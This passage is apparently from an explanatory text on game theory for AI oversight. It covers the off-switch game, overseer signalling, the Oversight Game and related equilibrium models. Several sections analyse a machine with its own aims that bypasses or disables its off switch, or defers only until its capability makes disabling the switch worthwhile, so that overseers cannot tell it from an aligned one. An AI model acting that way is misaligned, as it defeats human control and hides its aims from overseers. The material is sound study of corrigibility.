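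| Wide access, refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she assigns probability *m* to a request coming from a system with other aims, approving is worth 3(1 − *m*) − 7*m* = 3 − 10*m*. She approves if *m* is below 0.3.

In one sequential equilibrium, both kinds of system request wide access. The request gives her no information about which kind she faces, so *m* stays at 0.1, and she approves and expects 2. In another, both kinds use limited access because she would refuse a request, and she gets 1. Her refusal is rational if she thinks a surprising request has at least a 30% chance of coming from a system with other aims. The definition allows this belief, since systems with other aims might make the request by mistake about four times as often as the other kind. If both kinds made the mistake equally often, *m* would be 0.1 and she would approve. The theory does not establish which assumption about mistakes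 is right, so it cannot rule out either the permissive overseer or the strict one.

Sequential equilibrium does exclude some threats. If approving a system with other aims were worth 1 to her instead of −7, refusing would leave her worse off whatever she believed, so sequential equilibrium would rule out a plan to refuse every request. Subgame perfection would still accept that plan, because the only subgame is the whole game.

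In neither equilibrium does the overseer learn anything about the system's aims, because both kinds of system behave in the same way.

### The off-switch game

The best-known model of AI shutdown, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), reverses the uncertainty, so that the person knows what she wants and the machine is unsure. It addresses an old worry that a capable AI system with almost any goal has a reason to keep its off switch from working, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

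In their game, a machine is considering an action worth *U* to a person. She knows *U*, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, or turn itself off, or propose the action and let her decide:

```
Machine
 ├── Act ─────────────────────── U
 ├── Turn itself off ─────────── 0
 └── Defer ─── Person
                ├── Approve ──── U
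                └── Switch off ─ 0
```

Each ending has a single payoff because the machine's goal is to maximise the person's utility.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4 to the machine on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. If the machine defers, the person approves the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so the machine defers. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because it avoids the expected loss, and 8 more than turning itself off. The incentive to defer is the smaller of these two differences, 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is positive whenever the person always chooses correctly and the machine thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative.

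"The Off-Switch Game" does not present the result as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it is one when the person is rational. The person sees both *U* and the machine's move, so her decision starts a subgame. Subgame perfection therefore rules out a bad Nash equilibrium in which the machine acts because of her empty threat to press the switch whatever *U* is.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes changes the calculation. If she chooses wrongly with probability *q*, deferring is worth

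0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 10 + 0.2 × *q* × (−20) = 8 − 12*q*,

which is more than 4 when *q* is below 1/3. The more confident the machine is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Machine defers if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*q* | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*q* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*q* | 2% |

As a machine learns what people want, it becomes more confident and has less incentive to defer to them. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

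Designers could try to keep the machine uncertain, but in the paper's simulations, a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making it more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers its value to the person, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

The machine also gains from deferring only if the person's choice carries information about *U*. If she approved proposals at random with probability *p*, deferring would be worth 4*p*, which is never more than the 4 from acting.

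### A machine with other aims

The result depends on the machine and the person having the same payoff. Suppose instead that the machine gets 10 whenever the action goes ahead, whatever it is worth to her. Acting directly gives the machine 10, while deferring gives it 8 on average because she stops the action one time in five. The machine therefore bypasses the switch, and making it less certain of her preferences does not help, because its payoff does not depend on them. Her threat to switch it off after a bad proposal is credible, but the machine moves first and can remove that option.

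*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also objects that the off-switch result applies to an AI agent that is already trying to optimise a human's utility function, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to that goal.

Seeing a machine defer does not show that it meets the assumption. Suppose an attempt to disable the switch succeeds with probability *s*, and after a failed attempt the person turns the machine off. The machine with its own aim gets 10*s* from trying and 8 from deferring, so it defers as long as *s* is below 0.8. A machine that shares the person's aims defers too, so she sees the same behaviour from both and, by Bayes' rule, her estimate of the machine's aims does not change. If *s* rises above 0.8, perhaps because the machine becomes more capable, the machine with its own aim tries to disable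 the switch, and the person learns from the attempt which kind she has.

Even a machine that shares the person's aims may bypass the switch if it can learn about *U* in another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. With the numbers above, a machine that could find out *U* would get 8, which is more than 8 − 12*q* if the person ever makes mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another way to learn about *U* as a third condition on the result, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

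### Mistakes and misunderstandings

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the fallible person as a fixed pattern of behaviour. They assume that she errs less often when more is at stake, and that the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions and makes the person a player. A chance move decides whether she maximises her utility or minimises it, and the machine does not see the result. This makes the model a Bayesian game, in which players have private information about payoffs.

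Their formula allows different error rates for good and bad actions. If the person blocks a good action with probability *q*₁ and approves a bad one with probability *q*₂, deferring in the example above is worth 8(1 − *q*₁) − 4*q*₂. Deferring beats acting when 2*q*₁ + *q*₂ is below 1. A person who blocks half of the good actions therefore removes the incentive to defer, even if she never approves a bad one.

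Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that a fallible person does not minimise her own utility, and that the machine in this model never learns her preferences. They use a signalling game, a Bayesian game in which the informed player sends a message before the other acts. The person's message is a set of choices between options, from which the machine estimates her utility. When she makes mistakes, the machine stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that estimate. Forcing her to choose between options she cannot compare makes the problem worse, because she may reverse her choice the next time and so appear irrational.

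For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give the person's instruction absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks can justify ignoring it. They acknowledge that this priority would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's preferences. A designer would have to give it to the machine in some other way, and the model does not cover a machine that failed to acquire it.

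Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, assumes that the machine aims to satisfy the person's preferences but gives two reasons why it still might not defer. He uses a hotel example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and estimates that her utility from it is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking her first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, since she would approve 60% of the time and the hotel would then be worth 30 on average.

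Neth's first reason is that Rob might not value the information he would get by asking. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation, but his theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to know, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sophisticated agent should doubt that it will always update correctly. With any such doubt, there are some situations where refusing free information maximises expected utility.

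The second reason is that Rob might misunderstand the answer. Suppose he thinks Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a gain of only half a unit. If he mistakes yes for no or no for yes with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. He does better by booking without asking if ε is above about 1.2%, even though Alice never makes a mistake.

This decision-theoretic argument takes Alice's behaviour as fixed in advance and does not use an equilibrium concept. It shows that shared aims are not enough to make a machine defer. A machine with different aims would have further reasons to avoid asking.

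### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything that the machine knows. A capable AI system may well have information of its own. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side observe only part of the situation. One of their examples concerns an assistant with code for deleting a person's files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both of them:

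| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. She refuses on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore bypasses her half the time under the best plan, even though they share aims and neither makes mistakes.

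Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If she sees the whole number, the best plan has it run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send messages can also make it ask less, and in some games a single additional message changes the best plan from always asking to almost never asking. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, there is always a best plan that includes asking.

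Garber and colleagues look for optimal policy pairs, the plans that together give the highest expected payoff. With shared payoffs, any such pair is a Nash equilibrium, but the players can also settle on a worse one. Suppose the assistant asks only about legacy code and never runs modern code, while the person approves on version 1.0 and refuses on version 2.0. Given her plan, the assistant's expected payoff is 1.5 from asking about legacy code, 1 from running it without asking, and −2.5 from asking about modern code. Neither player can gain by changing plans alone, yet the expected payoff is 3/4 instead of 7/4. The person is asked with positive probability on either version, so her beliefs follow from Bayes' rule and this is a sequential equilibrium. An assistant and a person who had never coordinated could get stuck in it.

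The paper leaves perfect Bayesian equilibrium, repeated interaction and people who make mistakes for later work. It also assumes that the assistant and the person share the same payoffs. An assistant with other aims could claim that it was bypassing the person for her own good, and she would not have the information to check.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of the same game but makes the assistant defer by giving it a small set of designed utilities, rather than by relying on its uncertainty. One of these utilities takes account of whether the off switch still works. The guarantee covers assistants that have these utilities, so the problem becomes making sure that a trained system has them.

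### The Oversight Game

The models so far cover a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) covers a long sequence of them. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The system chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if it asks and she oversees.

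In the main version, both get the same reward, with a penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. In one experiment, the penalty is 50 and each cost is 0.1. When the proposed action is certain to be unsafe and the person can replace it with a safe one, both players' payoffs for that step are:

| | Trust | Oversee |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Ask** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

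Both "Ask, Oversee" and "Act, Trust" are Nash equilibria. If the person is not watching, asking achieves nothing and lowers the system's payoff by 0.1. If the system never asks, watching achieves nothing and lowers the person's payoff by the same amount. Raising the penalty does not remove the bad equilibrium, "Act, Trust". Subgame perfection does not rule it out either, because neither player can do better at any step by changing only their own choice. If the person could see the request before choosing, she would oversee after a request, so the system would ask, and backward induction would leave only the good outcome.

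A later model, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), gives each side private information and lets the person respond to what a request reveals. If the system asks only when it has seen a dangerous situation, she can infer the danger from the request. Asking more often can make her oversight less informed, because if the system also asks in harmless situations, she cannot tell from a request which kind of situation it has seen and has to apply the same correction to both.

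Overman and Bayati's first theorem concerns the system's incentive to act on its own. If switching from asking to acting in some situation does not make the system worse off, it does not make the person worse off either. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The game is a Markov potential game: whenever a player changes only their own policy, the change in their long-run payoff equals the change in a single function that both players share.
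2. The part of the person's payoff that lies outside this function does not fall when the system acts instead of asking. In other words, being asked is not a benefit in itself.

In the proof, the first condition ensures that any change that does not lower the system's payoff does not lower the shared function. The second ensures that the rest of the person's payoff does not fall, so her total does not fall either. Both conditions hold if the two players have the same reward, but the theorem is then trivial, because anything good for the system is also good for the person.

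The second theorem assumes that the players have identical rewards and that at least one pair of policies avoids every unsafe action. Under these assumptions, the lowest-cost safe pair is a Nash equilibrium if players may switch only to other safe policies. This restriction excludes the bad equilibrium by assumption. The theorem also covers only play from a given starting point, so it does not establish subgame perfection.

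Overman and Bayati also bound the person's loss when the rewards differ. If each player's reward stays within κ of a common reward at each step, a switch to acting that benefits the system can reduce the person's payoff by up to 4κ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the bound is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action. If the system's aims differ substantially from the person's, the bound is too loose to offer any protection.

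In grid-world experiments, the players found the good equilibrium. The system had learned a route before the experimenters put lava in its way. The simulated person did not know the goal and could only pick a random action that avoided the lava. The two players learned their policies separately, and the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. By the end, they used oversight at about 28% of steps.

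The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the system and the person. Over ten training runs, the model playing the system learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and its partner learned to oversee at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. No people took part, and both models trained on the same reward, so the experiment tested whether two cooperative learners could coordinate. A system with other aims could act without asking, and the game's rules would give the person no way to stop it.

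## Computing equilibria for multi-agent planning

Overman and Bayati's two learners reached a good equilibrium by trial and error, with no guarantee that they would. A designer who wants a guarantee has to compute what each agent should do and then check it. Planning software often returns a fixed sequence of actions, but subgame perfection applies to strategies (called policies in machine learning), which specify an action for every history.

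In an example from Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, two robots share a warehouse. Robot one fills orders and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. Robot two sees the speed but not the damage, and then decides whether to patrol. It gets 6 if everything ends up in working order. Patrolling costs it 1 and repairs any damage. Its expected payoffs are:

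| | Patrol | Don't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot one moved quickly** | 5 | 4 |
| **Robot one moved slowly** | 5 | 6 |

A fixed sequence for robot two consists of one action, either patrolling or not patrolling. Robot two gets 1 less than its best available payoff if it patrols after robot one moves slowly or doesn't patrol after robot one moves quickly. Only the policy of patrolling after a quick move and not after a slow one is a best reply in both subgames. Always patrolling is nevertheless part of a Nash equilibrium in which robot one moves quickly, because the slow move never occurs in that equilibrium. A fixed sequence can be subgame-perfect only if the same actions stay optimal whatever the others have done, as with defection in every round of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

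Policies take much more space to store than action sequences. If players take turns choosing among three actions for 20 moves, a sequence has 20 entries, but the players' policies need an entry for each of about 1.7 billion decision points. Backward induction visits each point once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. Adding ten moves makes the tree 59,049 times as large.

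### Stochastic games

Many histories leave the agents in the same situation. Two delivery robots that cannot share a square on a five-by-five grid have 25 × 24 = 600 possible joint positions. If each robot chooses among five moves in every round, 20 rounds can produce about 9 × 10²⁷ histories. When future rewards depend only on the robots' positions, a planner can treat all histories that end in the same positions alike.

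A stochastic game has a set of states. In each round the players see the state *s* and choose actions at the same time, written together as *a*. Player *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), and a chance move selects the next state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). A stationary policy gives the probabilities of a player's actions in each state, whatever the history or the date. If everyone follows stationary policies π, the value of state *s* to player *i* satisfies

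*V*ᵢ(*s*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) [*r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + δ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*ᵢ(*s*′)].

The bracket contains the reward now and the discounted value of what follows. Write *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) for it. The policies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if, in every state *s*, no player *i* has an action *b* that does better against the others' policies:

*V*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ Σ π₋ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ | *s*) *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *b*, *a*₋ᵢ), summing over the others' actions *a*₋ᵢ.

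This is the single-deviation test applied to states instead of histories. If the policies pass, no player can gain by switching to a policy that uses the whole history either, because when everyone else's policy is stationary, a player faces a one-person planning problem that has an optimal stationary policy.

If the game lasts a known number of rounds, backward induction needs one table of *Q* values for each state in each round, or 12,000 tables for the two robots over 20 rounds. The number of states still grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten robots on the same grid have about 12 trillion possible arrangements.

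Ignoring history can also rule out cooperation. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so its only Markov perfect equilibrium is permanent defection. If the designer includes in the state whether anyone has defected, permanent retaliation becomes a stationary policy and cooperation is possible again. The choice of states therefore partly determines which agreements the agents can keep.

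### The cost of a stationary equilibrium

A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies. Finding one is harder, because the value of each state depends on the players' policies, which must themselves be optimal given those values. With one player, or two with directly opposed interests, a planner can start from any guess and update the values repeatedly until they converge. In other games, the payoff table at a state can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the updates may never converge.

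Xiaotie Deng and colleagues showed in 2021 that computing an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game played once is already among the hardest problems in PPAD, so adding many states and an endless future does not move the task into a harder class.

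Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang found in 2022 that the problem stays hard when two players never move at the same time, even if the discount factor and margin of error are fixed. This is more surprising because each state then involves only one player's choice. Backward induction would solve such a game quickly if it had a known last round. The difficulty comes from requiring the same policy at every date.

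A planner can avoid it by letting policies depend on the round number. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.9. All rewards after round 66 are then worth less than 0.01 in total when discounted to the first round. If the planner solves the first 66 rounds by backward induction and fills in the rest arbitrarily, no player can gain as much as 0.01, discounted the same way, by departing from the plan. But the plan for round 66 was computed as if later rewards were worth nothing, and to a player who reaches that round they could be worth up to 9. The plan is therefore approximately a Nash equilibrium but may be far from subgame-perfect.

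Stationary equilibria can be easy to find when players only win or lose. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) studies games without chance moves in which players take turns moving a token around a graph. Some players want the token to reach a target, some want it to stay within a safe area, and others have simple goals about which places it visits infinitely often. For any mixture of these goals, a stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, and the paper's algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

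These equilibria may require randomisation. In one example, six players stand in a circle and pass a token to a neighbour. Three players, in alternate positions, want the token to leave their neighbourhood, which consists of themselves and the two people beside them. The other three want it never to leave theirs. Alluwaym and colleagues show that no deterministic stationary policies are stable from every starting position. Stability is possible if each player tosses a coin to decide which neighbour gets the token. The token then eventually travels all the way round, so the players who want it to leave succeed with probability 1. The others cannot prevent this, because their neighbours sometimes pass the token away from them.

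### Checking for an acceptable equilibrium

An algorithm that returns one equilibrium may return a bad one. The operator of an electricity grid would rather know whether some equilibrium balances supply and demand while giving every producer a reason to follow the rules. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies this as the constrained existence problem, the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's payoff falls within a given range. Even if such an equilibrium exists, the agents may not play it. To find out whether every equilibrium is acceptable, the operator has to check whether one exists with unacceptable payoffs.

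Brice works mainly with endless games in which players take turns moving a token on a graph. In a mean-payoff game, every move gives each player a reward, and each player wants a high long-run average. In a parity game, players win or lose depending on which places the token visits infinitely often. Such goals can express requirements like "answer every request".

*The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) illustrates the method with a small game. Ana controls point A and can wait there or move the token to point B. Ben controls B and can wait there or move the token to point C. Both get 1 if the token reaches C and 0 if it never does. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to always wait, since Ana gains nothing by moving the token to B if Ben would wait there. But this equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because if the token were at B, Ben would do better by moving it to C.

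The method puts a label λ(*v*) on each point *v*, giving the lowest payoff that the player in control would accept from there. The negotiation function then raises the labels:

nego(λ)(*v*) = min over σ₋ᵢ of (max over σᵢ of player *i*'s payoff),

where player *i* controls *v*. The minimum covers only those strategies of the other players that, after every history, leave some continuation in which everyone's requirements are met. In other words, the others may punish player *i*, but not in ways that they would have reason to abandon. In the example, the labels change as follows:

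| | A (Ana) | B (Ben) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | None |
| First application | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second application | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third application | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first, Ben may punish Ana by waiting at B, so she can count on only 0. But Ben can get 1 from B by moving on, so his requirement there becomes 1. Waiting doesn't meet that requirement, so Ana can now count on him to move on, and her label rises to 1. Further applications change nothing.

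A line of play can result from a Nash equilibrium if it meets the labels after the function's first application, and from a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it meets some set of labels that the function leaves unchanged. Waiting forever gives Ana 0, which meets her first label but not her final one. The result holds for parity and mean-payoff games, among others, because their payoffs do not depend on how play began and a worst admissible punishment always exists.

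Applying the function repeatedly can take exponential time in parity games and may never finish in mean-payoff games. Brice, Jean-François Raskin and Marie van den Bogaard avoided this by showing that a computer, given suitable labels and some supporting evidence, can quickly confirm that the labels are stable and that an acceptable line of play meets them. The problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are easy to check, and they also proved that it is as hard as any problem in that class.

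For other goals the question can be harder or unanswerable:

| Players' goals | Is there a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs in the required ranges? |
|---|---|
| Parity or mean payoff | NP-complete |
| Reaching a target or staying safe | PSPACE-complete, probably harder than NP |
| Discounted rewards | Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide |
| Keeping a resource, such as battery charge, from running out | No algorithm can always decide |
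| Expected payoffs with randomised strategies | No algorithm can always decide |

The uncertainty about discounted rewards matters in practice because most reinforcement learning uses them. Brice shows that the problem is at least as hard as a long-standing open question about whether a discounted sum can exactly equal a target value.

A mean-payoff game may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if players randomise. A common substitute is the weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing finitely many choices. Strategies form a weak equilibrium exactly when they pass the single-deviation test, and every mean-payoff game has a weak equilibrium. Brice proves that the constrained existence problem for weak equilibria is also NP-complete. Some weak equilibria include poor plans, such as Ana's plan to stop at every opportunity when only continuing for ever would benefit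 her. Nobody has settled whether every mean-payoff game has a randomised equilibrium in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating in any subgame.

Missing equilibria also complicate rational verification, which asks whether a given policy for one agent guarantees a result against every rational response by the others. If the others have no equilibrium response, the guarantee holds trivially, so a policy could pass by leaving them without one. Brice proposes instead testing the policy against the responses that come closest to equilibrium. In mean-payoff games, a computer with a fast solver for NP problems could run this test in polynomial time.

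### Influence diagrams

A game tree repeats the same decision for every history that can precede it. A multi-agent influence diagram represents each decision, chance event and payoff once, with arrows showing what affects each event or payoff and what the player knows at each decision. Ten successive yes-or-no choices and events give a tree 1,024 endings, while the diagram needs ten nodes for them, plus the payoffs. If each node depends on at most two others, a table with four rows can describe each node.

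The arrows also show which decisions a planner can solve separately. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one. The second taxi sees where the first has parked, so it can choose without knowing the first taxi's policy, but the first taxi needs to know the second's. The planner therefore solves the second decision before the first. When decisions depend on each other in a circle, the planner has to solve them together. A subgame of the diagram contains every decision and event that could affect the best choices inside it.

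A game's diagram can have more subgames than its tree. Suppose a worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to get a degree. The firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working, and decides whether to hire. Getting the job adds 3 to the worker's payoff, and getting a degree subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 2 by hiring a graduate and loses 1 by hiring anyone else.

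In one Nash equilibrium, the firm would refuse everyone, so no worker studies. This equilibrium is subgame-perfect in the game tree because the firm cannot tell which kind of graduate it faces, so its decision does not begin a subgame. In the diagram, the hiring decision is a subgame because there is no arrow from the worker's character to the firm's payoff. The firm would hire a graduate in that subgame, so both kinds of worker study.

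Hammond and colleagues use a version of this hiring problem to show that diagrams can rule out more empty threats. Sequential equilibrium would also rule out the threat in this example, because the firm gains from hiring a graduate whatever it believes about the graduate's character. The diagram rules it out without specifying beliefs, but only because the hidden character doesn't matter to the firm. If it did, the two decisions would depend on each other and neither would form a separate subgame.

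### What poker programs call a subgame

Poker programs also divide games into parts. They typically compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then work out the rest of the hand in more detail as they play. Their developers call this second step subgame solving. The rest of a poker hand is usually not a subgame in Selten's sense, because it begins at many possible histories, one for each combination of hidden cards, and no player knows which has occurred.

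Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who developed the poker program Libratus, use a coin game to show what can go wrong. Ana tosses a fair coin and looks at it without showing Ben. She can then sell the coin, which gives her 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails, or ask Ben to guess how it landed. If he guesses wrongly, she gets 1, and if he guesses correctly, she gets −1. Ben loses whatever she gains.

Ben's best policy depends on what Ana could have gained by selling, even though she has already turned that option down when he moves. If he treated the guess as a separate, even contest and guessed heads half the time, Ana would sell heads for 0.5 and make him guess on tails, where she breaks even, for an average gain of 0.25. If he guesses heads only a quarter of the time, playing gives her 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails, the same as selling, and her average gain is zero. If the two sale prices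 were swapped, he would have to guess heads three quarters of the time.

To re-solve part of a poker hand safely, a program has to track what the opponent could have obtained elsewhere with each possible set of private cards, and make sure its new strategy does not make reaching this part more attractive to the opponent. A true subgame can be solved without this information.

Many poker programs rely on counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself repeatedly, records how much better each action would have done at each decision (its regret), and shifts towards actions with higher regret. For two players with opposed interests, this approaches a Nash equilibrium, but play at off-path histories can remain poor. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) adapts the method to also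 compute beliefs and reduce regret at every decision given those beliefs.

They use Giacomo Bonanno's definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which ranks histories by plausibility. An action that a strategy uses leaves the history's plausibility unchanged, and any other action lowers it. Players assign positive probability only to the most plausible histories that fit what they have seen. In van Damme's first drawing of his game, where Ana would choose Top if she stayed, Ben therefore cannot believe that she would choose Bottom.

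Konicki and colleagues prove that their algorithm works for two players with directly opposed interests. For other two-player games they have experimental evidence of good accuracy and reasonable running times, but no proof. An overseer and an AI system usually have partly shared interests, so the proof would not cover them.

### Agents that create or teach other agents

The number of agents may depend on what they do. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Precup and Perkins, 2026) models agents that can create others, up to a fixed maximum. It treats agents that do not exist yet as players whose only action is to do nothing. This turns the model into a stochastic game with a fixed set of players, so it has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem.

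Sharma and colleagues also state that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if the game has a last round, everyone sees all actions, and agents remember what they have done and observed. Their proof assumes that each round begins a subgame. That requires the agents to know the current state, but in the model they see only part of it, and seeing one another's actions need not reveal the rest. The conclusion still holds because the game is finite, so it has a sequential equilibrium, which is always subgame-perfect. With hidden states, though, subgame perfection may rule out few empty threats.

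A designer can set the rules of interaction so that the desired behavior is an equilibrium, instead of searching for an equilibrium under existing rules. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) does this for agents that repeatedly choose among the same options without knowing which has the highest average reward. Trying an uncertain option produces information that everyone can use, but each agent would rather leave the exploring to others. The designer cannot pay agents to explore and can reward them only with information.

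In each round of the mechanism, collaborating agents first reveal which option they chose. Those that followed the joint plan then exchange their results and pass on everything they have received. An agent leaves when it expects to do no better by collaborating than alone. If agents exchanged results before revealing their choices, one could take the option that currently looked best, collect the others' findings and then leave. With suitable joint plans, the guaranteed limit on each agent's average loss from not knowing the best option is roughly divided by the square root of the number of agents, so it can be half as large with four agents as with one.

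Following these rules is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. Suppose an agent leaves, then secretly shares its results with one collaborator but not another. The collaborators then have different information and may disagree about who is still taking part. The better-informed one may prefer to keep its advantage, and nobody can prove that a message was not sent.

Barnea and colleagues add an opening phase in which agents report whether they know of any departure from the rules. If anyone reports one, every agent works alone from then on, which is an equilibrium of the remaining game. They prove that at least two agents observe every departure. If one of them reports it, the other gains nothing by denying it, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. As with permanent retaliation, the weakness is that a single accidental departure ends the collaboration for everyone.

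## Commitments, threats and agents that can read each other's code

Subgame perfection takes the players' means of commitment as given. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game can first bind itself to fight, in full view of the entrant. The entrant's payoff again comes first:

```
Incumbent
 ├── Stay free ─── Entrant
 │                  ├── Stay out ──────────────────── (0, 2)
 │                  └── Enter ─── Incumbent
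 │                                 ├── Accommodate ── (1, 1)
 │                                 └── Fight ──────── (−1, −1)
 └── Bind ──────── Entrant
                    ├── Stay out ──────────────────── (0, 2)
                    └── Enter (a fight follows) ───── (−1, −1)
```

The branch after "Stay free" is the original game, which is worth 1 to the incumbent. After "Bind", the entrant stays out and the incumbent gets 2. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the incumbent therefore binds itself and never has to fight. The ability to bind itself is worth 1 to the incumbent.

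Commitment can also make a promise credible. Suppose Ana moves first in the prisoner's dilemma and Ben promises to cooperate if she does. Ana can't rely on this promise if Ben is free to break it, because he does better by defecting. But if he can bind himself to copy her move, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates and both get 3 instead of 1.

For a commitment to work, the other player has to see it. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) cites a 1995 result by the economist Kyle Bagwell that even slight noise in what the other player observes can remove the benefit of committing. Suppose that committing lowers the incumbent's payoff by 0.1 and the entrant misreads the incumbent's choice 1% of the time. If the entrant were certain that the incumbent had committed, it would dismiss any sign to the contrary as a misreading and stay out. The incumbent could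 then gain 0.1 by not committing, so there is no equilibrium in which it always commits.

If both players randomise, the incumbent can keep most of the value of commitment. In one equilibrium, the incumbent binds itself 99% of the time, and the entrant enters about 10% of the time when it sees no commitment. The incumbent's expected payoff is almost 1.9, nearly as much as with a perfectly visible commitment. In another equilibrium, the incumbent never binds itself, the entrant always enters, and the incumbent gets 1.

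### Extortion and collision

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up freedom of action. This works for extortion as well as deterrence. Suppose Ana demands a concession that is worth 3 to her and costs Ben 3, and threatens to spend 1 on a smear campaign that costs him 5 if he refuses. Without commitment, Ben can ignore the threat, because running the campaign after he refuses would only lose Ana money. If she visibly binds herself to run it, he concedes.

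Ben could make a binding commitment to refuse before Ana acts, and she would then have no reason to threaten him. But if each commits before learning of the other's commitment, he refuses, she runs the campaign, and both lose.

The game of chicken has the same danger on both sides. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
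| **Straight** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If Ana throws her steering wheel out of the window and Ben sees it, he swerves and she gets 3. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

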